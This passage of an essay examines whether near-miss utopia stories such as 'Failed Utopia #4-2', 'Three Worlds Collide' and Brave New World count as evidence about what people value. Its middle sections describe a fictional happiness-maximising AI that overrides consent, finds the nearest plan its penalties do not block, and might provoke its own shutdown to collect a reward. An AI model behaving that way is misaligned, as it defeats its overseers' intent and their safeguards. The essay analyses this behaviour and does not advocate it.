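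The single part also stops when Akon boards the alien ship. Readers see people dreading the change and killing themselves to avoid it, but not how anyone lives afterwards. The authorities hide the suicides from the Superhappies, who would have tried to stop them. A reader who recoils from this ending is mostly reacting to a terrible few weeks before the change, so the reaction is weak evidence about a life without pain.

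### Does fiction convey experience?

Yudkowsky's main defence in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* has three premises. The first is that non-fiction communicates knowledge while fiction communicates experience. His example is a scene from one of his earlier stories, in which a teacher fires questions at a student, Brennan, and the correct answer each time is "less than a second". The teacher then asks how long it takes Brennan to change his mind when a new argument defeats his favourite theory. Brennan gives the same answer, and the teacher shouts at him for completing a pattern. A reader who has been following the pattern is tempted by the wrong answer too, and Yudkowsky doubts that abstract arguments could teach the same lesson.

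He is probably right about that scene, partly because he knows what it is like to catch himself completing a pattern. One commenter pointed out that he hadn't learned this from a novel. The commenter argued that conveying an experience may require a narrative, but not a fictional one, and that there is plenty of real drama to write about.

Writers of near-miss stories can't take that advice, because nobody has lived in the worlds they describe. Yudkowsky has presumably been afraid of losing something, so he can draw on experience when he writes Akon's fear. He can only guess what life would be like after aliens had removed pain, embarrassment and heartbreak. A story like this can therefore convey what people would feel on hearing the offer much better than what they would feel after accepting it. Both are relevant to whether the offer is good, but a reader may think that the first reaction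 shows what the second would be.

### Was *Uncle Tom's Cabin* a valid argument?

Yudkowsky's second premise is that Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) was a valid argument against slavery as well as a historically powerful one. He holds that human morality is partly built out of sympathy. Beings who felt nothing at another's pain would have a different morality, and would be asking a different question when they asked what they should do. A scene in which a mother loses her child therefore triggers part of the reader's moral judgement. He suggests that for some people no amount of abstract argument would do this, and they would go on seeing slavery as a good profit on something they owned.

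Yudkowsky explained this in terms of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. A commenter objected that most neuroscientists in the field saw no consistent evidence that these cells explain how people understand each other. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the phrase as shorthand for whatever makes people empathise, and his argument still holds with that broader meaning.

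Another objection was that nearly everybody accepted slavery for thousands of years, and they can't all have lacked sympathy. Yudkowsky replied that sympathy has an off switch, and that it might take an argument or a real-life event to turn it back on. This is plausible, but it makes sympathy a less reliable guide, since a reader who feels nothing may just have it switched off.

The sharpest criticism came from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain. He argued that a reader's sympathy for somebody hurt by a policy doesn't justify concluding that the policy is immoral and must stop. He imagined a novel about a girl whom greedy bosses abuse in a sweatshop until she dies of her injuries. It would make as moving a case for banning sweatshops as Stowe made for banning slavery, but he thought the question of sweatshops was more complicated, and the arguments on the other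 side harder to turn into a novel. He compared judging a policy this way to citing one freezing night as evidence against global warming.

Yvain was right about logical validity. Yudkowsky's premise is easier to defend as a claim about what the novel adds to an argument. Most readers already believed that inflicting terrible suffering needs a very good justification. Stowe made them feel that slavery inflicted it, and no justification was good enough. In Yvain's sweatshop, the reader's sympathy establishes that the girl's suffering counts, but somebody still has to compare it with what she and others would do if the factory closed.

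Yudkowsky gave an example of this problem himself. People in his circle have long debated whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. The researcher Stuart Armstrong argued against the torture by writing a short story about the victim. Yudkowsky, who thought the specks were worse, said the proper reply would be one story for every speck. He tried to send a message repeating "dust speck" for about a thousand lines, but the mailing software blocked it. Readers sympathise with the people a writer describes, and their sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number left out. In "Three Worlds Collide", readers know the crew well and meet almost nobody from Huygens.

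The comparison with Stowe has another weakness. Yudkowsky grants that if the slaves had had no inner lives, her book would have been "a lie in a deeper sense than being fictional". Its force as an argument therefore depended on facts outside the book that people could check. In 1853 Stowe published *A Key to Uncle Tom's Cabin*, a collection of documents meant to show that such things happened, but nobody could compile similar evidence for "Three Worlds Collide".

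Hanson doubted the novel had changed many slaveholders' minds. He thought well-written, widely recommended fiction against slavery did more to show readers where fashionable opinion was going than to persuade them. If he was right, readers' reactions to any famous cautionary tale partly reflect what they think they are expected to feel.

### Are concrete scenes harder to twist?

The third premise directly answers Hanson. Yudkowsky argues that abstract argument is easier to abuse than fiction because it leaves the arguer more freedom. Anyone can say "slavery is good for the slave", but it is harder to write a believable story in which a slave benefits from slavery, because readers are more likely to notice what doesn't follow when they see it acted out.

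The novels written in reply to *Uncle Tom's Cabin* come close to testing this. In the years after it appeared, writers who supported slavery published more than twenty of them, many about kind masters and contented slaves. Stowe's novel sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year, and hardly anyone now reads the replies, which gives Yudkowsky some support. But the replies did find readers at the time. Mary Henderson Eastman's *Aunt Phillis's Cabin* (1852), one of the best known, sold tens of thousands of copies. A convincing false story may be harder to write than a false generalisation, but it is clearly not very hard when readers want to believe it.

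Yudkowsky's reason for trusting scenes comes from construal level theory, a psychological account of how distance affects thought. According to *Near/Far Thinking*, people think about what is here and now in concrete detail, and about what is remote more schematically, with more confident predictions and more polarised judgements. Hanson called these the near and far modes. Yudkowsky argued that a story can bring readers closer to the near mode than an argument can, and Yvain thought this was the most useful sentence in his post.

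Hanson replies in *Beware Detached Detail* that vividness isn't enough. Detail keeps people honest in their thinking when it has to fit their own lives, and the detail in fiction mostly doesn't. A little girl may imagine her wedding in great detail without being much constrained by any wedding she has attended. Abstract agendas shape the details of such fantasies, and of fiction, more than experience does. He adds that people rarely watch films about helping poor neighbours, which would be uncomfortably close to their own lives.

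This distinction favours Stowe over Yudkowsky. Her first readers lived in a country with millions of slaves, and some had to decide whether to help a fugitive at the door. A false detail could contradict something they knew. However vivid the writing in "Three Worlds Collide", its readers had no experience of aliens, exploding stars or the merging of species, so they had almost nothing to check its details against.

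A reader's reaction also depends on how a story is told, as one of Yudkowsky's examples shows. He contrasts the bare statement that non-Catholics go to hell with a story about a kind Protestant who dies trying to save a child and then has molten lead poured down her throat. He also mentions an episode of *South Park* in which the newly dead learn that the correct religion was Mormonism, and groan. Both stories are about people damned for choosing the wrong church, but the first would horrify most readers and the second makes them laugh. A concrete scene can therefore hide a moral problem as well as expose it.

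Yudkowsky wrote that fiction can bypass some readers' critical faculties even when nobody abuses it. He had always been ambivalent about publishing longer stories about the future, and was happier using fiction for shorter philosophical points. By that standard, an eight-part novella with two endings is a doubtful use of fiction.

### Why readers refuse an author's moral rulings

Philosophers have noticed that authors also have limited power over readers' moral judgements. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume observed that readers of old poems easily forgive mistaken beliefs about the world, but not a poet who describes vicious behaviour without condemning it. "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments," he wrote. Philosophers now call this imaginative resistance.

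Kendall Walton revived the problem in the 1990s with a one-sentence story in which Giselda kills her baby and the narrator says she did the right thing, because the baby was a girl. Readers will accept that Giselda exists, that she killed the child and even that everyone in her village approved, but not that the killing was right. They decide instead that the narrator or the author has repulsive views.

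Brian Weatherson's example, from 2004, is less grim in tone. Jack and Jill stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway and hold up traffic. A driver called Craig shoots them, and traffic starts moving again. The story ends with the claim that Craig did the right thing, because they should have argued somewhere else. Readers again accept everything in the story except that final claim.

Tamar Gendler argued in 2000 that such readers are unwilling, rather than unable, to go along with the author. To show that people can imagine very strange things when they see no harm in it, she wrote a fable in which God punishes mathematicians by decreeing that twelve is no longer the sum of two primes. Readers happily follow this. She thought they balk at Giselda because the author seems to be asking them to apply a moral view from the story to the real world.

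Weatherson attributed the difficulty to the way moral facts depend on other facts. An act is right or wrong because of what happened, who suffered and what the person intended. An author who has already described all this can't add a moral conclusion that those facts don't support. The same thing happens outside morality. Stephen Yablo imagined a story in which children on a treasure hunt need an oval and find one, a five-fingered maple leaf. Readers don't accept that the leaf was oval, because the author has already told them its shape.

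Imaginative resistance is the best reason to treat the verdict on a near-miss story as the reader's own. Readers take an author's word that a world has two moons, but they judge for themselves whether it is good. If authors could decide that too, the reader's verdict would only repeat what the author had put in. The humans in "Three Worlds Collide" have legalised rape, and readers can accept that these people believe this is right without agreeing with them.

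The quality of this evidence depends partly on why readers resist. On Weatherson's account, a reader who refuses a ruling has found that it doesn't follow from the facts by the reader's own standards, which is what someone choosing an alignment target would want to know. On Gendler's account, the refusal may also express a wish not to be associated with a view, so readers may reject a world because approving of it would make them look callous. In a 2014 study, Shen-yi Liao, Nina Strohminger and Chandra Sripada found that genre also affected what readers would accept, with an Aztec myth meeting less resistance than a police procedural. Science fiction readers, who expect unfamiliar customs, may be more accommodating than most.

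Readers can resist an author's moral ruling, but they generally accept the author's facts, and an author who controls the facts can usually get readers to accept the ruling too. Suppose Weatherson had added that Jack was about to set off a bomb that would have killed everyone on the motorway, and that Craig knew it. Readers would then agree that Craig did the right thing, without any change in their values.

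One commenter on "Three Worlds Collide" couldn't see how refusing the Superhappies was worth fifteen billion lives if, as in the story, they could remove suffering and leave art and love in place. But the commenter didn't believe a real brain would allow that. Removing pain would probably drive people mad, and removing shame and guilt would make them antisocial. Each repair would require another, until the result was more Superhappy than human. Two readers with identical values could therefore reach opposite verdicts if only one of them believed what the story assumes about brains. Another commenter asked why escaping the Superhappies was worth destroying Huygens but not Earth, and found no argument in the story for drawing the line there.

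### Do readers learn anything from fiction?

Whether fiction can teach is a much older question, and some philosophers answer it by comparing novels with experiments. Catherine Elgin, in "Fiction as Thought Experiment" (2014), argues that both work by exemplification. A paint sample shows a colour by being that colour and leaving out nearly everything else about a wall. A laboratory experiment isolates one process in the same way. Elgin has also discussed Jane Austen's remark that three or four families in a country village are the very thing to work on. Austen's small cast removes distractions, so the reader can notice patterns in how people treat each other that are just as present in a city but harder to see there.

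Giving the Superhappies in "Three Worlds Collide" friends, curiosity and inventions may have weakened Yudkowsky's message, as All The Tropes argues, but it made the story a better thought experiment. Wireheading takes away pain along with most of what people do with their lives, whereas the Superhappies feel no pain but still do many of those things. A reader who still doesn't want to become like them must have some other objection, and can try to find out what it is. The story's cannibalism, coercion and exploding star make this harder, because the reader may be reacting to those instead.

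Jerome Stolnitz argued in "On the Cognitive Triviality of Art" (1992) that what people learn from literature is hardly worth knowing. When he tried to state the truth in *Pride and Prejudice*, he got something like the claim that pride and prejudice keep attractive people apart. He also pointed out that the arts have no method of confirming such truths, and that nobody tries to resolve the contradictions between works.

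Near-miss stories can help readers work out what they value, though they are easy to dismiss as trivial. "Three Worlds Collide" seems to teach that people want more from life than pleasure, which few of its readers can have doubted. Noël Carroll has a good general answer to the charge of triviality. He thinks literature can work like philosophers' thought experiments, which don't give people new information either but help them see what they already believe and how their concepts apply. A reader who knows that people value more than pleasure may still have no idea whether they would give up heartbreak if somebody offered, and Yudkowsky's story makes them decide.

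Stolnitz's point about confirmation is harder to answer. When Stowe and Eastman contradicted each other about how slaves lived, people could check their accounts against conditions on plantations, court records and the testimony of former slaves. If one novelist makes a painless world seem wonderful and another makes it seem empty, readers have no comparable sources to check.

Gregory Currie's doubts, developed in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), are about readers more than books. He accepts that people could learn from fiction, but thinks there is little evidence of how much they do. People can feel they have gained an insight without having learned anything, and literature has nothing like the habits of checking that scientists rely on. The anonymous reader in 2009 had much the same worry. That reader had noticed a change of mind, but could not tell by introspection whether it came from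 understanding something or from skilful persuasion.

Currie's doubts have less force when the question is what readers value, because their reaction is then part of what we want to find out. But a reader can be appalled by the acceptance ending and still be wrong about why, and the usual claim about a near-miss story is about why readers react as they do. Someone who finishes "Three Worlds Collide" convinced that a good life needs some pain may have discovered a value they hold, or may still be reacting to the parents who killed their children.

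## How an author's choices shape the reader's reaction

Readers can work out why a story appals them by asking where each detail came from. Entailed details are those a machine would bring about if it competently pursued the story's target. Added details are those the author included although the target doesn't require them. Recoiling from an entailed detail gives readers a reason to doubt the target, but recoiling from an added one may only show that the author's choices, deliberate or not, led them to the intended verdict for reasons other than the target.

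"Failed Utopia #4-2" suits this kind of sorting because it is only a few pages long, its machine explains itself at length, and readers and Yudkowsky left more than 250 comments below it.

### What the maker asked for

The machine tells its own history as a fairy tale about a nearly wise fool who finds an infant genie and brings it up. The fool wishes for people to be happy, because he thinks this wish contains all the others. He uses famous tales to teach the genie that hard work is better for people than unearned wealth, and that love lasts longer than possessions. When the genie innocently asks about drugs, pleasant lies and arranging people's lives for them, he adds the bans on lying and tampering with minds, and another on arranging people's lives.

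Yudkowsky reveals only a couple of the other precautions. One is the 90 per cent shutdown rule. Another apparently stops the machine from raising subjects that people wrongly think they understand, so it doesn't call itself an artificial intelligence until somebody else does.

The bans contribute as much to the disaster as the goal does. Without the ban on altering minds, the machine could have adjusted what men and women want from each other and left the marriages alone. Yudkowsky preferred something similar in *Interpersonal Entanglement*, published just before the story. He argued that evolution gave men and women conflicting reproductive interests and left them poorly suited to making each other happy. He could easily imagine the sexes retreating to opposite sides of the galaxy with ideal artificial partners, and found that sad. He was willing to bet that "a few psychological nudges"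 to both sexes could solve 90 per cent of the needless frustration for large parts of the population.

Yudkowsky's story can therefore count as evidence against giving a machine the goal of happiness plus a list of prohibitions, but not against the goal of happiness alone. Without the list, the machine might have nudged everyone gently or wired up their pleasure centres, and neither happens in the story.

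The article *Nearest unblocked strategy* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out a general argument that such lists fail, using a similar example. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it gets cleverer, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points from any plan in which it does that. It switches to cocaine. When they ban the known drugs, it thinks about inventing a new one. When they ban it from forcing drugs on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin to volunteers. Finally, when it is too powerful for anyone to edit, it notices that it could alter brains to make their own opiates.

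The general pattern is that some plan X scores highest, the programmers add a penalty to exclude it, and the machine moves to the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. Arbital gives three conditions for this. The machine must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, the world must be too complicated for anyone to list all the similar plans, and the goal must leave out some of what people value. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square has the same effect, but nobody can check every way of making people happy.

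Yudkowsky's machine fits the pattern quite well. It may not change Stephen Grass's mind directly, so it changes his wife, his home and his planet, and expects his mind to follow. One early reader thought this was the most horrifying part. By the time the two sexes had built spaceships, they would be too happy to want each other back. (It also looks like a breach of the ban on arranging people's lives, but Yudkowsky never gives the exact wording.)

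The heroin example is as imaginary as the story, so it clarifies the argument but adds no observations to support it. A commenter on the Arbital article accepted the reasoning but doubted that anyone would build a system that maximises one thing subject to improvised penalties, because the design looks doomed from the start. If the commenter is right, "Failed Utopia #4-2" is a good objection to a proposal that few people would now make. But some very early proposals aimed AI at human happiness, and anyone who still wants to do that, adding safeguards as problems appear, should take the story seriously.

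### Sorting the details

The machine's disregard for consent follows from its design. Its maker left out a rule requiring consent because he knew that people can be wrong about what will make them happy. Without that rule, a machine built to maximise happiness will override a refusal whenever it predicts that doing so will increase happiness.

Stephen's separation from his wife, Helen, follows from the machine's target only if Yudkowsky's stipulation about men and women is true. Even then, the target doesn't explain why he also loses his daughter, Lisa. The machine talks only about what men and women want from each other as partners, and gives no reason why a father would be happier without his daughter, or anybody without their mother, their brother or half of their friends. This added detail is powerful, since many readers who could accept the end of a marriage will not accept the loss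 of a child. It may have been an oversight, as Yudkowsky wrote the story in one night.

Stephen's new companion follows partly from the machine's target. If no existing woman can make him as happy as possible, and the machine may not alter his mind, then a machine that can create people has a reason to create one for him. But the target doesn't require her to look like a captive princess in a picture book, or to be weeping on the floor of a stone cell five minutes after her creation.

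She is also conscious, which changes the moral question. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky objected to artificial lovers who are not conscious. He thought people would lose the complexity of being involved with another mind, and he treated creating conscious beings to serve as lovers as a separate objection. The story's companions, the verthandi, have feelings, and he told readers that he imagined them with individual personalities and that men sometimes reject them. The story therefore hardly tests the essay's main objection, and readers who hate the arrangement may be more worried about her than about Stephen.

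The machine appears as a withered, sexless old person who, the narrator says, might as well be wearing a sign saying "VILLAIN". It also calls itself evil. The machine's target doesn't require any of this, but within the plot, it may be inviting Stephen to hate it so that he won't blame the woman. One reader suggested that her distress had the same purpose.

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) gives some reason to think that a machine's looks can affect how people judge it. Laakasuo showed 624 people a picture of a human or one of four robots, and asked them to judge its decisions in dilemmas where harming one person would save others. People condemned the decision to harm more strongly when a creepy-looking robot made it than when a human or a pleasanter-looking robot did. People approved more of creepy robots when they refused. The effect was modest, and it disappeared in a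 second study that used symbolic faces instead of realistic pictures. A few words of description may work more like a symbol than a photograph, so the experiment doesn't show that a kindly-looking machine would have changed many readers' minds about Stephen's new life.

The machine's words probably affect the reader more than its face does. A machine this powerful could plausibly know how people would have wanted its maker to program it, so its knowledge follows from the story's premise. But the premise doesn't require the machine to admit this to Stephen, because a ban on lying doesn't oblige it to volunteer the case against itself.

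The admission also gets around readers' resistance to an author's moral rulings, because Yudkowsky can stipulate, as a fact about the plot, what fully informed people would want. That fact settles the moral question for anyone who shares his view that an AI should aim at roughly what such people would want, and the best-informed character in the story gives the verdict before the reader reaches it. Yudkowsky later warned readers against reading too much into how the machine talks, explaining that the faster he wrote, the more all his characters sounded like him.

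The 90 per cent rule is one of the precautions, so it is part of the story's target. It also shows readers that nearly everyone alive shares Stephen's horror, though some found the figure hard to believe. One pointed out that "the human species" includes children too young to wish anyone dead, and concluded that the machine must have done something much worse that the story doesn't show.

The rule also removes the quickest way to reunite families. If some people were still miserable after a year, a machine that wanted them happy would have a good reason to bring their families back together, but this one no longer exists. The men can travel to the women only after rebuilding an industrial civilisation, which will take decades, and the machine expected Helen to have stopped waiting by then. A permanent mistake is more frightening than a temporary one, and this one is permanent because of a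 safeguard rather than the pursuit of happiness.

The last detail is that the story ends a few minutes after Stephen wakes up, with him being sick on the grass of Mars. The machine predicts that humanity will be considerably happier "starting around a week from now", so readers see only the period before it expects its plan to work.

People tend to misjudge this sort of situation. *Using emotion to guide decisions* describes research in which people overestimated how long they would suffer after a break-up, because they focused on the central event and forgot how quickly they would adapt. But Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) note in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* that people sometimes underestimate their future feelings or predict them accurately. Their 209 participants overestimated how positive they would feel the next day by only two or three points out of 100. The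 study covered ordinary days, so this result may not apply when a machine sends people's families to another planet, and nobody has measured how people recover from that.

In the companion essay, Yudkowsky recalls a friend who wanted to spend a million years having sex with "catgirls", and attributes this partly to a bias towards focusing on the moment of hearing the good news. Stephen's story raises the same problem with bad news, because it ends at the moment of hearing it.

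An ending set ten years later wouldn't necessarily be fairer. It might show Stephen contentedly building a windmill with his new partner and hardly thinking about Lisa. Some readers would take this as proof that the machine had been right, and others would find it more sinister than the vomiting. These latter readers would object even if Stephen were happy, and a longer story would at least have made that clear.

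### Would a competent maximiser have done this?

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore has argued that a machine confused enough to read "maximise human pleasure" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused to become dangerous. This objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's machine, which understands what people want but isn't guided by it. A reader can still doubt whether the machine is any good at producing happiness.

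The shutdown is the clearest reason for doubt. A machine that can predict every argument Stephen will make should have predicted that 90 per cent of humanity would ask for its death, and one reader pointed out that it could have prevented this by doing nothing. Another replied that the precaution might be a plain rule with no penalty, which would give the machine no reason to avoid triggering it. But a machine that wants people to be happy already has a reason to stay, since it could deal with accidents and help anyone who failed to adapt. A third suggestion was that the maker had attached an enormous reward to dying on request, so the machine set out to make everyone ask. That would make the plot consistent, but it would change the machine's goal from human happiness to its own death, with human misery as the means.

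The machine could also have been gentler. One reader imagined it leaving everybody on Earth and introducing the verthandi, and their male equivalents, as new neighbours. If the new partners are as wonderful as the machine believes, many people would choose them without being kidnapped. Stephen probably wouldn't, because he keeps his promises, and a machine that counts only happiness has a reason to break up a happy marriage to create a happier one. So the machine's goal may require some coercion, but emptying the Earth without warning is much harder to justify as a way of making people happy.

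On the other hand, Yudkowsky may have made the machine's goal look better than it is. His machine can create conscious people in minutes. If every happy person counts, it should fill the solar system with trillions of blissful new people, and the six billion or so existing humans would hardly matter. It would behave as it does in the story only if "people" meant those already alive, or if one of the unseen precautions forbade creating new people in such numbers. Yudkowsky told his readers that he hadn't meant the scenario to be probable, and that most programmers this foolish would get everyone killed.

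### The argument in the comments

Many of the first readers didn't see what was wrong with the story's world. One called it an epic improvement on the present and on almost every utopia they had read about. Others pointed out that nobody would age or die violently, and that single people would be much better off. Another asked why a few decades of separation would matter to people who would stay young.

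Yudkowsky was a bit shocked that readers defended the world in "Failed Utopia #4-2". He wondered whether they were trying too hard to be contrarian, and would have attacked the same world if he had called it "Successful Utopia #4-2". That is a fair suspicion, but if the word "Failed" could push contrary readers to defend the world, it could also push more obliging readers to condemn it. Nobody tested the story with both titles, so we can't know how many readers of either kind there were.

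The readers offered better explanations than contrarianism. One said that people tend to settle for a future that is good enough, and that this one offered survival, happiness, some self-determination and worthwhile goals. Another blamed Yudkowsky for having spent months convincing them that a badly made AI would probably kill everybody, which made immortality on Mars with a beautiful companion seem like a weak warning.

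One reader reversed their verdict on the story, although the text had not changed. In 2009 they found its world so frightening that they gave twenty dollars to the research institute where Yudkowsky worked. Four years later they replied to their own comment, saying they now thought the story's world was better than the present one because the winners gained more than the losers lost. They also thought politics had made them exaggerate their horror, since they had wanted a future with less division between men and women and the story offered the opposite.

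Other readers objected to how the story portrays women. One said Yudkowsky had written as if there were exactly two genders, everyone were heterosexual, and men had no use for women except romance. The reader added that Stephen never mentions a female colleague or a woman he plays board games with, and that any five-year-old would have asked about friends who are girls. Defenders replied that Stephen has about ten minutes to be horrified, that extra characters would dilute his grief, and that the machine is supposed to be wrong.

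The defence explains Stephen's silence better than it explains the premise. Yudkowsky wrote in his own voice that the sexes are badly matched, though he thought modest changes could fix most of the trouble, so the machine's claim exaggerates a view he held. The story also leaves out Helen's side. Women receive companions of their own, but the machine refuses to tell Stephen anything about them. Yudkowsky wondered whether as many women would defend a version told from Helen's point of view, but unfortunately he didn't write one. A reader who dislikes the story may be rejecting his ideas about women. Disliking those ideas, like disliking the machine's wrinkles, is not a reason to reject happiness as a target.

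### Better than what?

Much of this disagreement disappears once people say what they are comparing the story's world with. Yudkowsky admitted that he would probably press a button that replaced the real world with the story's, because real people were dying and the swap would leave more time to build a better AI. He still considered the story's future a failure. He also approved of a reader's name for this kind of future, "mehtopia", which is much better than the present but much worse than it could have been.

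MacAskill makes the same point about the future in general, which could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall radically short of what is possible. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* makes this idea more exact by defining the best feasible future as the one humanity would get if things went better than in 99.99 per cent of the ways they could go. A future is "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of that one. People who would give up a future for a coin toss between the best feasible future and early extinction think it falls below that threshold.

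A reader might prefer Stephen's Mars to the present but still choose the coin toss over Mars. Such a reader thinks the machine improved the world but wasted more than half of what was possible. The readers who called it an improvement and the author who called it a failure could all have held this opinion.

Using the best feasible future as the standard is a problem because almost everything fails it. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, wonderfully happy and at peace, with minimal suffering among animals, and argues that even this could miss most of the value available. It might be far too small, for example, or it might mistreat digital minds without anyone noticing. If that is right, a machine would produce a failed utopia by pursuing nearly any target, including whichever one the critic prefers to happiness, so falling short of the best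 is not a weakness specific to happiness.

Someone choosing a target for an AI would find it useful to compare what different targets would lead to. "Failed Utopia #4-2" doesn't offer that comparison. Its machine says that people would have wanted different programming, but not what the programming would have been or what sort of life would have followed. One commenter complained that the story depends on a third possibility, much better than either the present or Stephen's Mars, which Yudkowsky never describes. Readers have to imagine this better world for themselves, so they don't see the faults that a description might reveal.

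### Ways to stack a deck

Other authors can do most of what Yudkowsky did here, on purpose or by accident:

- They can make the agent repulsive, like the withered figure in the cell.
- They can add a loss that the target doesn't explain. Stephen loses his daughter because of a theory about romance.
- They can have a well-informed character announce the verdict, as the machine does when it says how people would have wanted it programmed.
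- They can report that everyone else agrees. Nearly 90 per cent of humanity has asked for the machine's death before Stephen has left his cell.
- They can make the mistake irreversible for reasons unrelated to the goal. The machine vanishes before it can correct anything.
- They can stop at the worst moment, a week before the promised happiness is due to start.
- They can leave out a better option. The ban on altering minds excludes the small changes that Yudkowsky favoured, and Huxley later regretted a similar gap in *Brave New World*.
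- They can put the verdict in the title.

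## Brave New World and the case against engineered happiness

*Brave New World* has a longer record as evidence than any other near-miss utopia story. Opponents of cloning, mood-altering drugs and genetic enhancement have cited it, usually to show what happens when a society puts happiness above everything else. That reading assumes Huxley's World State puts happiness first, but Huxley gave conflicting indications of whether it does.

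### What the World State is after

*Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) gives the state's motto, "Community, Identity, Stability", on its first page. To maintain stability, the state breeds five castes, from clever Alphas down to Epsilons, whom it stunts before birth. At the end of each shift, workers queue for the drug soma. The daily ration is four half-gramme tablets, or six on Saturdays.

Mustapha Mond, one of ten World Controllers, defends the system in chapter 16 of *Brave New World*. The Savage asks him why the state doesn't make everyone an Alpha. Mond replies that the Controllers once gave Cyprus to 22,000 Alphas and left them to run it. They fought over who should do the menial jobs, and within six years a civil war had killed 19,000 of them. The survivors asked the Controllers to take over again.

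Mond also explains why the lower castes work seven and a half hours a day when three or four would be enough. The Controllers tried a four-hour day throughout Ireland, but it only caused unrest and a large rise in soma consumption. They therefore leave thousands of labour-saving inventions unused and keep a third of the population growing food that factories could make.

Mond takes these invented experiments to show that a contented society needs castes and long hours, but the Controllers never ran the obvious third one. Mond has an office full of plans for abolishing drudgery, and nobody gave them to the Alphas, who had fought over it. The Irish workers couldn't cope with leisure, but the state had bred and trained them to have no use for it.

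The World State doesn't maximise happiness, although Mond talks as if happiness were his goal. He gave up physics to serve other people's happiness, which he calls "a hard master". In an earlier chapter, he suppresses a brilliant biology paper because it might shake the higher castes' faith in happiness as the supreme good. But he also says that the lower castes are happier than the Alphas. A state that aimed for as much happiness as possible would make very few Alphas, or look for ways to cheer them up. This one keeps a ninth of its people at the top because its rulers think that proportion works best, and exiles the ones who don't fit in.

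In a foreword to the 1946 edition, Huxley wrote that the World State's rulers aimed for social stability. He predicted that governments would one day pay for vast research projects on "the problem of happiness", meaning how to make people love their servitude. On this account, the rulers keep citizens content mainly because contented people don't rebel.

Someone who cites the novel against happiness could reply that a happiness-maximiser would want stability too. The World State grew out of a war fought with anthrax bombs, and wars make people miserable. That would explain why the state keeps order, but not why it stopped trying to improve anything. Its chemists took six years to develop soma, and a state devoted to happiness would have kept them working to improve it, but people are still taking the same drug about four and a half centuries later.

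### Kass takes the novel to Congress

Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who became one of America's best-known bioethicists, has relied on *Brave New World* since the 1970s. In NYU's note on his early essay *The New Biology*, the reviewer calls the novel his "fictional Exhibit number 1".

Kass argued in *Aldous Huxley Brave New World*, a short magazine essay from 2000, that Huxley's dystopia is more troubling than George Orwell's because it gives people what they want. Its rulers have got rid of disease, war, pain and grief, as decent people would like to do, but its people don't read, think, love or govern themselves. Kass thought these losses were inseparable from the gains. He took Huxley to be suggesting that we must choose between a human world full of misery and the "squalid happiness" of a biotechnical one.

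A year later, a committee of the House of Representatives was considering a ban on human cloning. In *The Ethics of Cloning*, Kass (2001) gave the committee four arguments for the ban: cloning would be an unethical experiment on the future child, threaten the child's individuality, turn having children into a kind of manufacture, and give parents too much power. Kass did not rely on Huxley's novel for these arguments, but used it to tell Congress where cloning would lead. He called the creation of life in laboratories the gateway to a Brave New World "not only in fiction but also in fact".

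Kass's one large change to Huxley's story was to drop the World Controllers. He thought free people with open markets and compassionate doctors would reach the same place by choosing health, comfort and pleasure. This makes the warning more relevant to a democracy, but it removes most of what causes the damage in the novel. Mond, a World Controller, locks the Bible in a safe, bans Shakespeare, censors research and exiles people with ideas of their own. He would have no reason to do this if contentment alone destroyed people's interest in truth and beauty. Kass therefore needed his own explanation of how free people would lose art, science and love.

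He also treated readers' disgust as evidence that Huxley's world is bad. He was heartened that the novel still revolted people, and he told Congress that most Americans were "not yet so degraded or so cynical" as to feel otherwise. But no reaction from readers could count against this argument, because he could take a lack of disgust as a sign that the decline had already started.

### Fukuyama and the President's Council

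In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that Huxley was right, and that the greatest danger of biotechnology is that it may change human nature. He notes that hardly anybody in *Brave New World* is hurt in the ordinary sense, which makes it hard to say what is wrong with its society. His answer is that its people have lost part of what makes them human.

The philosopher Russell Blackford summarises Fukuyama's argument in *Who's Afraid of the Brave New World?* (2003). Fukuyama argued that humans are special because they combine reason, language, moral choice and emotion in ways that make politics, art and religion possible. He thought these qualities depended on one another, so he wanted to protect all of them, even from technologies meant to relieve pain.

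The argument depends on whether a technology can remove misery and leave the rest of life intact. Mond says it can't, because nobody can write tragedies in a stable world, but he is a character Huxley invented, so his saying so doesn't show that it's true.

Kass also chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, which George W. Bush set up in 2001. The council's report, *Beyond Therapy* (2003), was more cautious than Kass had been. It said that it was pointing to possible hazards and making no predictions, and it considered only uses of technology that people choose for themselves or, with good intentions, for their children.

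Even so, the Council used the novel as evidence twice. It wrote that few people would want to live in Huxley's world even as an Alpha, but cited no survey to support this guess. It also wrote that Huxley "strongly suggests" that the desire for excellence fades once technology can provide easy contentment. That treats an invented event as support for a causal claim, and one of Huxley's own characters doesn't fit the claim. Helmholtz Watson is a successful Alpha who writes propaganda and longs to write something better. When Mond exiles him, he asks for a place with a thoroughly bad climate because he thinks storms might help his writing.

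The President's Council on Bioethics made a better argument, one that didn't depend on Huxley, in its chapter on happiness. The Council worried that drugs would separate people's feelings from what they do and what happens to them. Lady Macbeth, cured of her guilt, would still be a murderer. People sometimes cheat to win, but they would rather have won fairly, and nobody wants to feel that their life is flourishing when it isn't. The Council thought that drugs that managed people's moods threatened to give them this "fraudulent happiness".

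Readers can test this on themselves by asking whether they would take a pill that made them proud of work they hadn't done. The pill changes only one thing in a person's life, so it is a much cleaner thought experiment than *Brave New World*. But journalists remembered the novel. VOA's *Debate Opens Questions on Future of Biotechnology and Medicine* (2004) introduced the Council's report by describing Huxley's hatcheries and soma, then invited its audience to replace soma with Prozac.

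### What a resemblance proves

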